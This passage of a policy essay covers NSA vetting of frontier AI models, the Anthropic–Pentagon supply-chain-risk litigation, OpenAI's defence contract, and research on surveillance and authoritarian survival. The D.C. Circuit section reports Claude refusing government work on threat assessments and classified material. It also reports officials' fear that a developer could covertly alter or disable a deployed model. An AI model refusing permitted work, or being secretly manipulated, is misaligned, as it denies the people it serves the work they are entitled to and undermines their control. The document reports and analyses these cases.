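That process can take longer than a 30-day window. A disputed flaw can take 13 business days to reach the review board, which usually meets once a month. In the example, a flaw found on day 2 might reach the board around day 20, and the board might not decide until after the partners had the model. The maker would probably hear nothing in the meantime, so a slow decision would have much the same effect as a decision to keep the flaw secret.

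The number of flaws is another problem. Agencies that disclosed 39 flaws in a year can't individually debate each of the thousands that Mythos found. They would need general rules, such as always reporting flaws in medical equipment, and those rules could matter more than any single decision. The order doesn't include any such rules.

The process also exempts flaws restricted by an agreement with a company. A nondisclosure agreement with an AI developer would normally protect details of the model, not the flaws it finds in other companies' software. But if the agreement were worded broadly enough, an agency might argue that the exemption applied. There is no public evidence that any agency has done this, but outsiders could not easily find out.

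### One agency with several jobs

The NSA helps test models, decides which ones are covered, can influence who gets them next, and reportedly explores using them for attacks. It also defends government networks, and these jobs can conflict. If its testers discovered that a new model easily finds a flaw NSA hackers have relied on for years, software makers would need that model quickly. The hackers would prefer a delay, or a list of partners that leaves out the maker of the flawed program. The testers and the hackers both work for the director who decides whether the model is covered.

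Nobody has shown that the NSA held back a model for this reason. The closest known case came in April, when the White House refused to give 70 more companies access to Mythos, partly to protect the government's own access, but the reports do not attribute that decision to the NSA. In December the agency also warned the public about weak encryption, even though stronger encryption makes its own codebreakers' work somewhat harder. The conflict still justifies outside checks, though so far it is not evidence of abuse.

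Defenders of the arrangement reply that nobody else could do the work. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. The main civilian alternative is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give it early access. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

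The reply is probably right about 2026, but it is a weaker argument for a permanent arrangement, because the government could give CAISI more people and computers. In May the White House approved $9 billion for AI chips to address the intelligence agencies' own shortage, subject to approval by Congress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The NSA could also lend experts to CAISI while someone else decided which models were covered.

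Britain separates the jobs more clearly. The AI Security Institute is not part of GCHQ, although it consulted GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre when designing its harder tests. The institute publishes its main results, and its December report disclosed an error in its own setup. The American benchmark is classified. The British reports show that a government can publish scores and weaknesses without revealing methods that could help attackers. The separation has limits, however. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts got access to Mythos through the institute.

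### Why defenders should go first

There is a strong case for giving defenders a head start, whoever does the testing. If a developer released a hacking model to everyone at once, criminals would get it on the same day as hospitals, and they would need to find only one flaw that a hospital hadn't yet fixed. Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Curry's article links to a report that Mozilla used Mythos to help fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

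The NSA also has to defend classified networks that few outsiders are allowed to see, and its red teams need the best available model to find weaknesses in them. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix flaws within hours. Most can't work that fast, so a few weeks' warning is valuable.

This argument supports early access for repairing software. Officials who want the NSA to use the same model for attacks need a different argument. Tom's Hardware summarises theirs as the need to gain the upper hand early because adversaries will also use such models. That argument has some merit, since breaking into a Chinese military network might reveal a planned attack that an agency waiting for the public version might miss. But the same head start would also give the agency an advantage over everyone else who uses the same software, including Americans.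 The two arguments lead to different rules, yet a single 30-day window covers both uses.

### Unannounced reviews

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several models, and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The same article covered the reported request to pause research on encryption.

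VandeHei doesn't name the models, the sources or the reasons. "Rejected" could mean that officials gave an order, or gave advice that the company took. The difference matters because the June order rules out using its early-access scheme to require permission for a release. But the report fits what was already known. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and in August *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret work on safety measures and lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

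Holding back a dangerous model could prevent a lot of harm, but doing so in secret is harder to justify. A company that receives a formal refusal can challenge it in court, and Congress can ask whether the government treats every developer alike. If officials stop a model through a private conversation, a rival may never learn that it was treated more strictly, and the public can't tell whether the concern was safety, politics or the NSA's own use of the model. Officials could keep the technical details secret and still publish how many models they have held back, for how long and under what authority.

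### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

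The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend policies. Its reported charter includes cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and civil liberties. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force is also considering whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton said in a television interview that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

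Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies that want to use these models. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly helped Clayton get the job, which is a reasonable inference. Clayton receives intelligence about foreign hackers, so he is well placed to understand the threat. But he now also leads the work on rules for AI companies, and he has a strong interest in their cooperation with his agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no authorisation from Congress, so the president can change or close it whenever he likes.

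On 3 December the task force met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitments the White House announced that day did not include an outside check on how the NSA uses the models it receives.

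## Whether companies can limit what a government does with their tools

Private companies build the best AI models, and intelligence agencies also rely on them for phone records, emails and cloud storage. A company can therefore sometimes limit what the state does by refusing to cooperate. This check is weak if the government can compel the company, punish it or switch to a competitor.

### Qwest, Yahoo and immunity

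After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked large American phone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. Qwest, which served 14 western states, refused. In 2006, a lawyer for its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant and learned that it had none and didn't want to seek one. *USA Today* reported that Qwest suggested going to the surveillance court, but the NSA declined because the court might not agree. The newspaper also reported that the agency hinted Qwest could lose classified contracts if it refused.

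Other companies cooperated, so Qwest's refusal mainly protected calls between its own customers. Nacchio later claimed, while defending himself against insider trading charges, that the NSA had punished Qwest by denying it a contract. Nobody has proved that claim, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007.

Yahoo had less choice, because by then Congress had passed the temporary 2007 law that came before Section 702. When the government demanded foreign targets' messages that November, Yahoo argued that the demands violated the Fourth Amendment. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008. Yahoo wanted to hold off until its appeal was decided, so the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Ten weeks of refusal would have cost about $1.8 billion. Yahoo began handing over data in May and lost its appeal in August. The court kept Yahoo's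 name secret until 2013, so its customers did not know it had fought and could not support it.

Customers had filed about 40 lawsuits over the phone companies' part in the warrantless programme. In July 2008 Congress required judges to dismiss such a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. Supporters argued that the companies had helped in good faith after the September 11 attacks, and that others would hesitate in the next emergency if these companies had to pay damages. That was a fair point about the companies, but the law protected those that helped from their customers' lawsuits, while a company that refused could still face fines or lose contracts.

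A more recent refusal, outside the United States, had some effect. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The *Guardian*'s sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

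American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

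That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the exclusions. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

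Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, making it the first American company to receive the label. The following day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

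Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the actions challenged in her court, including the president's order. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

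In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Lin's final ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

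Michael warned in his risk assessment that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see the Pentagon's prompts. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that nobody had given a concrete reason to suspect Anthropic.

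This evidence also shows how little control Anthropic had. Its two exclusions were only promises in a contract. The company could not detect or stop a violation, so it depended on the government to keep its word. The promises may still have had some value, since an official who knew a use broke the contract might have objected or told an inspector general.

Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, lawfully end its contracts and choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

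### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

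Katsas relied partly on Claude's own refusals. Anthropic trains its models to decline some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused work that government users wanted. The refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic later built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse other tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract.

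The two courts were applying different laws.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first passed in 2011 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also "otherwise manipulate" it |
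| Is Anthropic a risk? | No, because openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage | Yes, because limits on the model can count even if the motive is good |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |

The D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company that builds trucks with a speed limiter might pose a supply-chain risk if the army wanted to drive faster. Henderson argued that the majority had stretched the word further than Congress intended. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can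 Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

The different definitions do not explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. They disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the president's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which went far beyond protecting military computers. But she reached the same conclusion about a designation that Hegseth signed on the same day, and over the same dispute, as the one before the Washington court.

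Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which strongly supports Lin's view. The majority's view also has some support, because Hegseth first made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. However, the disagreement had been in the news since January, so the timing does not rule out retaliation. The Pentagon probably acted for both reasons.

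Both rulings were still in force in November. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but the president's government-wide ban remained blocked. The NSA, part of the same department, had meanwhile been using Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government's appeal against Lin's March ruling was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

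### What "lawful" leaves open

Limiting American agencies to "all lawful uses" of a tool still permits a great deal of surveillance. They generally don't need a warrant to buy Americans' data from brokers, collect communications in bulk abroad or search Section 702 data for an American's messages.

Suppose an agency buys phone location data, copies public social media posts, and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest and had criticised the president. The agency's lawyers might argue that each step was lawful. The people on the list would probably never find out, so no judge would rule on that argument.

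The government's own lawyers are usually the first to judge whether a use is lawful, often in secret. In 2001 John Yoo concluded that the president could ignore the 1978 surveillance law, and in 2006 the surveillance court accepted that every American's call records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. A company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had little basis for refusing to help with either programme, and it might not have been allowed to read the legal reasoning.

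A contract that names a forbidden use avoids some of this problem, because the use stays forbidden even if the government's lawyers decide it is legal. The contract still needs to define that use clearly. Anthropic's exclusion covered "mass surveillance of Americans", for example, and the two sides could disagree about whether searching for 19,000 political donors counts.

### OpenAI's agreement

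OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow use for "all lawful purposes" but contain limits. After critics said the surveillance clause was too weak, OpenAI revised it within days. In the new clause, the Pentagon agrees not to intentionally use the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

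OpenAI's clause on purchased data is more explicit than the short description of Anthropic's exclusion. But the word "intentionally" could allow surveillance that officials describe as accidental, such as collecting Americans' messages while targeting foreigners. OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could loosen part of that limit by changing its own policy.

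Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the company's deal with the Pentagon in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He argues that the contract's wording matters less than how OpenAI enforces it. The agreement lets OpenAI run its own safeguards and place its engineers with the Pentagon, which could give it a better view of how officials use its models than Anthropic had. Barak also says that OpenAI will not work with the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency for now, and that the company has promised to announce any change. The contract does not cover agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the FBI or ICE, and Barak admits that it doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners.

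Barak thinks safeguards could prevent mass surveillance without catching every request, because it requires huge numbers of them. This is plausible if OpenAI can see the requests and is willing to refuse them. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusing riskier. If the Pentagon came to dislike one of OpenAI's safeguards, it could argue that the company, like Anthropic, was manipulating its model.

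### Should a company have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise held that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but thinks a company can decline to support uses it considers unsafe or undemocratic.

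A commander also needs to know beforehand whether a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their exclusions if the Pentagon phoned for permission at the time. If that is accurate, it would be a bad arrangement for an officer facing an incoming missile. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

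Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin's ruling allows it to. They are much weaker reasons for stopping the tax agency from using Claude, or for telling a company that makes military boots that it can't use Claude for its accounts. The designation the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower, but it still does more than end a contract, because it restricts other companies' choices in their Pentagon work.

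Seventeen former senior national security officials from administrations of both parties warned the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They also argued that no company could keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Trade associations told Lin their members feared similar treatment. The punishment could therefore affect companies that never argue with the Pentagon, because they would see what refusing had cost Anthropic. Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect.

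Later events showed that Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, was right to doubt the government's legal position when the company refused to take part in the programme. The public and most of Congress knew nothing about the programme in 2001, so a phone company's lawyers were among the few people able to object. An AI company may also be one of the few able to object, but only if it can see what the agency is doing.

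A company's power to veto government uses of its tools is itself a form of concentrated power. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want to be complicit in a major escalation. Whether or not he was right, one businessman had limited the military options of a country at war. An AI company could also choose its limits for commercial or political reasons, or drop them when it needed money. Its limits may also protect only some people. Anthropic's exclusion covers mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners.

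The size of this problem depends on how easily a government can replace the company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so its refusal gave it little power over the military. If only one company had a model good enough for a task, its refusal would be a much stronger check, but its executives would also have far more power over an elected government.

Congress could write limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would reduce the need for either the Pentagon or its suppliers to have the final say. The argument that elected officials should decide supports legislation more than it supports leaving the limits to the Secretary of War, who is appointed. A law would also bind suppliers that never objected to these uses, and it would still apply if the Pentagon changed suppliers.

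## What studies find about surveillance, dissent and the survival of governments

Surveillance might reduce open dissent, keep a government in power longer, or give the security agency more power over the rest of the state. The last of these could be bad for the ruler, because a secret police chief can become strong enough to overthrow the president he works for. These outcomes don't always occur together. East Germans rarely protested in large numbers between 1953 and 1989, but when they did in 1989, the Stasi could not save the government.

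Researchers have measured how surveillance affects protest, arrests, reading habits and trust. The evidence on how it affects the survival of governments is much weaker, and the evidence on surveillance agencies' power over their own rulers comes mostly from history.

### Protest in China

The best evidence that AI reduces protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. They compared prefectures, each the size of a city and its surroundings.

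Comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy AI where there has been unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture, and the police can't control the weather. The researchers tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and surveillance cameras cut it by half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals,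 schools and other non-police bodies also made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run places buying more technology.

The main weakness is that the police still chose how much AI to buy. A prefecture that bought a lot may also have recruited more informants, for example. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of the four main versions of the calculation it meets only a loose standard for statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, though the results were similar for demands and threats.

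The purchases also helped the AI industry. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including commercial ones, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control protest may therefore improve the AI that it and other governments can buy later.

### More arrests and fewer services

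In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) explains why better surveillance might change how a government treats everyone, including people who never protest. A ruler who doesn't know who his committed opponents are can't arrest them, and arresting people at random makes new enemies. He can instead spend money on things everybody uses, such as hospitals, so that moderate critics have less reason to join the committed ones. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

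Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system that reached different counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras. Xu compared changes in counties with the system to changes in counties without it over the same years.

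After the first phase, counties with the system spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicted. A second method, which accounts for each county's earlier spending, gives 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Their welfare and farm spending grew more slowly than in other counties. After the later phase, counties with the new cameras each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, against an average of 0.13, so detentions almost doubled. These counties also had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected.

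The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete, and they include money for fighting ordinary crime. The prisoner data cover just 4,531 detentions over 12 years, because they depend on what human rights groups can discover. By 2017 the gap in detentions between the camera counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The study shows that the state repressed more people, but it can't show whether dissent fell because it doesn't measure protest.

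A government can also punish opponents without arresting them. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and gave officials the list in an easy-to-use program. Xu cites research that found a 5 percent fall in earnings among people identified as opponents.

The Chinese data in both studies end by 2020, before police could use today's language models. These models could make targeted arrests easier, because they can pick out an organiser from ordinary messages before anyone appears in front of a camera. They also give dissidents more reason to keep their plans off their phones.

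### What people stop reading

Surveillance may also lead people whom no agency would arrest to avoid lawful activities because someone might be watching. Researchers call this a chilling effect. They had a chance to measure it after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, because millions of people suddenly learned how much the NSA could see.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* compared the level and trend of traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, before and after the disclosures. The articles had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. According to Citizen Lab's summary of the results, *Chilling Effects* (2016), traffic fell by nearly 30 percent, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive. That difference would be expected if readers were worried about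 being watched.

However, Penney chose the articles from a Department of Homeland Security list of keywords rather than at random, and traffic to such articles depends heavily on the news. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, less than two months before the disclosures, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high that spring and fallen afterwards for reasons unrelated to Snowden. Page views also can't show why someone didn't open an article.

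In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. People rated how sensitive each term was, including whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government. One version of the paper reports that searches fell by roughly 10 percent for the terms most likely to cause such trouble. In a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker acknowledged that there were many reasons to expect no effect.

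Some coverage greatly overstated the result. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, calls it a "wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The post describes a small but definite change in the United States and none in other countries. The Google data measure a term's popularity relative to other searches, so they cannot show how many people searched for it or how many changed their behaviour. In Germany, distrust of how governments and companies handle data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority of internet users said they had changed how they managed their own data.

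Some people probably avoided sensitive topics after the disclosures. But this is little evidence that surveillance weakened political opposition, because few people who read about topics such as dirty bombs are organizing protests.

AI could strengthen the effect. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay from July 2026, describes hypothetical systems that detect every minor offence and fine people immediately. It argues that society came to accept same-sex relationships and marijuana partly because some people broke the law and showed others that little harm followed. If the essay's prediction that such surveillance will slow social progress is right, counts of protests and page views would miss much of the damage, because they don't record the illegal behaviour that people never tried.

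### Trust after the Stasi

Surveillance can also do harm that outlasts the government responsible. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied East Germans after reunification. In the 1980s, the share of people spying for the Stasi ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties. Counties with many informants may have differed in other ways, so comparing all counties would be unreliable.

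Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany was highly centralised, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their areas, so these neighbours could have different numbers of informants because of the border between them. The researchers used a long-running household survey and sorted people by where they had lived in 1989. They also predicted each county's number of informants from the average for the rest of its district, which reduces the influence of anything peculiar to that county.

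An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informants, equal to more than a third of the average, had these effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

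The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, so the effect lasted at least 14 years after the Berlin Wall opened. People who don't vote or follow politics do less to hold officials to account, which makes it easier for a later government to concentrate power.

The method depends on the district border making a real difference to the number of informants, but the difference was modest. The share of informants differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in separate districts, compared with 0.121 between neighbours in the same district. The method also assumes that the districts were alike in other ways that affect trust and income. This is fairly plausible, because the researchers found no relevant differences between the neighbouring counties in data from the 1920s and 1930s, and the districts had no power to make laws.

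It is less clear whether the result applies to digital surveillance. The Stasi recruited people's friends and colleagues, which gave East Germans good reason to distrust those around them. A government that reads messages with software doesn't need to recruit informers. This might damage trust between neighbours less, but trust in the state just as much.

### Does surveillance keep governments in power?

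Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use a mathematical model to explain why a government can become better at preventing dissent without becoming safer. The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, which means stopping an opposition group before it can organise. The group chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. *S*(*r*) is the chance that the government stops the group early, and *G*(*p*) is the chance that the group brings the government down if it does get organised. The chance that the government falls is

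[1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*).

New technology makes it easier for the opposition to organise and for the government to prevent it. A mobile phone, for example, helps activists plan a march but also helps the police find them. The government represses more when it expects the opposition to try harder, but the opposition tries less hard when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to be wasted. Dragu and Lupu prove that, in this model, better technology always leads to more preventive repression and makes the group less likely to get organised. But the technology may make a group that does get organised more likely to win, so the government's overall risk of losing can rise or fall.

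An invented example shows both possibilities. Let *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and let each side's cost be the square of its effort divided by 2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology. Neither side can gain by changing its effort when *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²).

| Technology (*t*) | Government stops the group early | Group wins if it gets organised | Government falls |
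|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

Here, improving technology first endangers the government and then protects it. In the last step, organised groups' chances of success fall from 50 to 40 percent, but most of the government's gain comes from groups that never form. A study of only the organised groups would miss that part of the gain. Dragu and Lupu suggest that movements like Solidarity in communist Poland, or the young activists who planned Egypt's first mass protests in 2011, would be less likely to emerge as technology improves. The number of protesters shot could also fall because repression has succeeded in preventing protests.

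In the model, even a technology that helps only the opposition increases repression, because the government responds to the greater threat. The government would rather block such a technology.

The model leaves out many of the ways governments fall, such as coups, wars and the loss of a foreign protector. Comparisons between countries could in principle capture these, and autocracies that rely more on digital repression do tend to last longer. But stable regimes also have more time and money to build surveillance systems, so the correlation doesn't establish whether digital repression helps them last. Barez and colleagues take no position on whether AI has been a central cause of the recent worldwide shift towards authoritarian government.

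There are many contrary cases. Diễn Đàn's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* notes that social media helped remove four of the world's longest-ruling dictators in the early 2010s, in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen, although it mainly argues that autocrats have since learned to use technology for themselves. The Shah of Iran fell in 1979 despite his feared secret police, SAVAK. Syria had several large intelligence agencies and spied on its citizens online, but rebels took Damascus in December 2024 after an offensive lasting less than two weeks. President Bashar al-Assad's army largely collapsed, and his allies Russia and Iran did not save him.

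Surveillance can help a government find the people organising against it, but it can't make soldiers fight for a president they no longer support or persuade a foreign ally to send troops. Still, these cases don't prove that surveillance was useless. The Assad family ruled Syria for more than 50 years, and nobody knows how long its rule would have lasted without its secret police.

In a democracy, a government also has to win elections. Poland's ruling party won in 2019, the year that Pegasus users hacked the opposition's campaign chief, but nobody has shown that the hacking decided the result. The party lost power after the 2023 election despite the government's access to Pegasus.

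### When the agency threatens its ruler

None of these studies measured whether a security agency gained power over its own government or became better able to defy the country's leaders. Xu found that surveillance led to larger security budgets, which could help an agency gain influence. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

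Security chiefs have turned against the governments they served. In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, the KCIA, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, who ran a separate military security agency, led the investigation into the killing. He used that position to seize control of the army in December and became president the following year. In August 1991 the head of the Soviet KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup was meant to preserve the Soviet Union, but it failed within days and hastened the country's end.

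An agency can also escape control without attacking the ruler. Lichter and colleagues cite accounts that East Germany's top leaders, the Politburo, did not control the Stasi from the mid-1950s on. The Stasi never tried to seize power, perhaps because its chiefs did not disagree with the government they served.

Xu argues that digital surveillance could make rulers safer from their own security services because it needs fewer human agents. There would be fewer officers to bribe, recruit into a plot or send into the streets. But each remaining agent could do much more. An official who can search everyone's messages can probably search those of ministers too, and may learn before the president does which ministers are disloyal.

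Rulers often protect themselves by dividing intelligence work among rival agencies, as the Assads did in Syria, so that no single chief knows everything. This division weakens surveillance more when agencies use AI, because a model can find more connections when phone records, bank payments and camera footage are in one system. A ruler who wants the most effective surveillance therefore has to trust whoever runs that system.

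## The argument that it is for our own good

Citizens as well as rulers have to trust the officials who run surveillance. Officials usually ask for that trust on the grounds that the capability protects everyone. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A grave threat exists.
2. The capability would reduce it.
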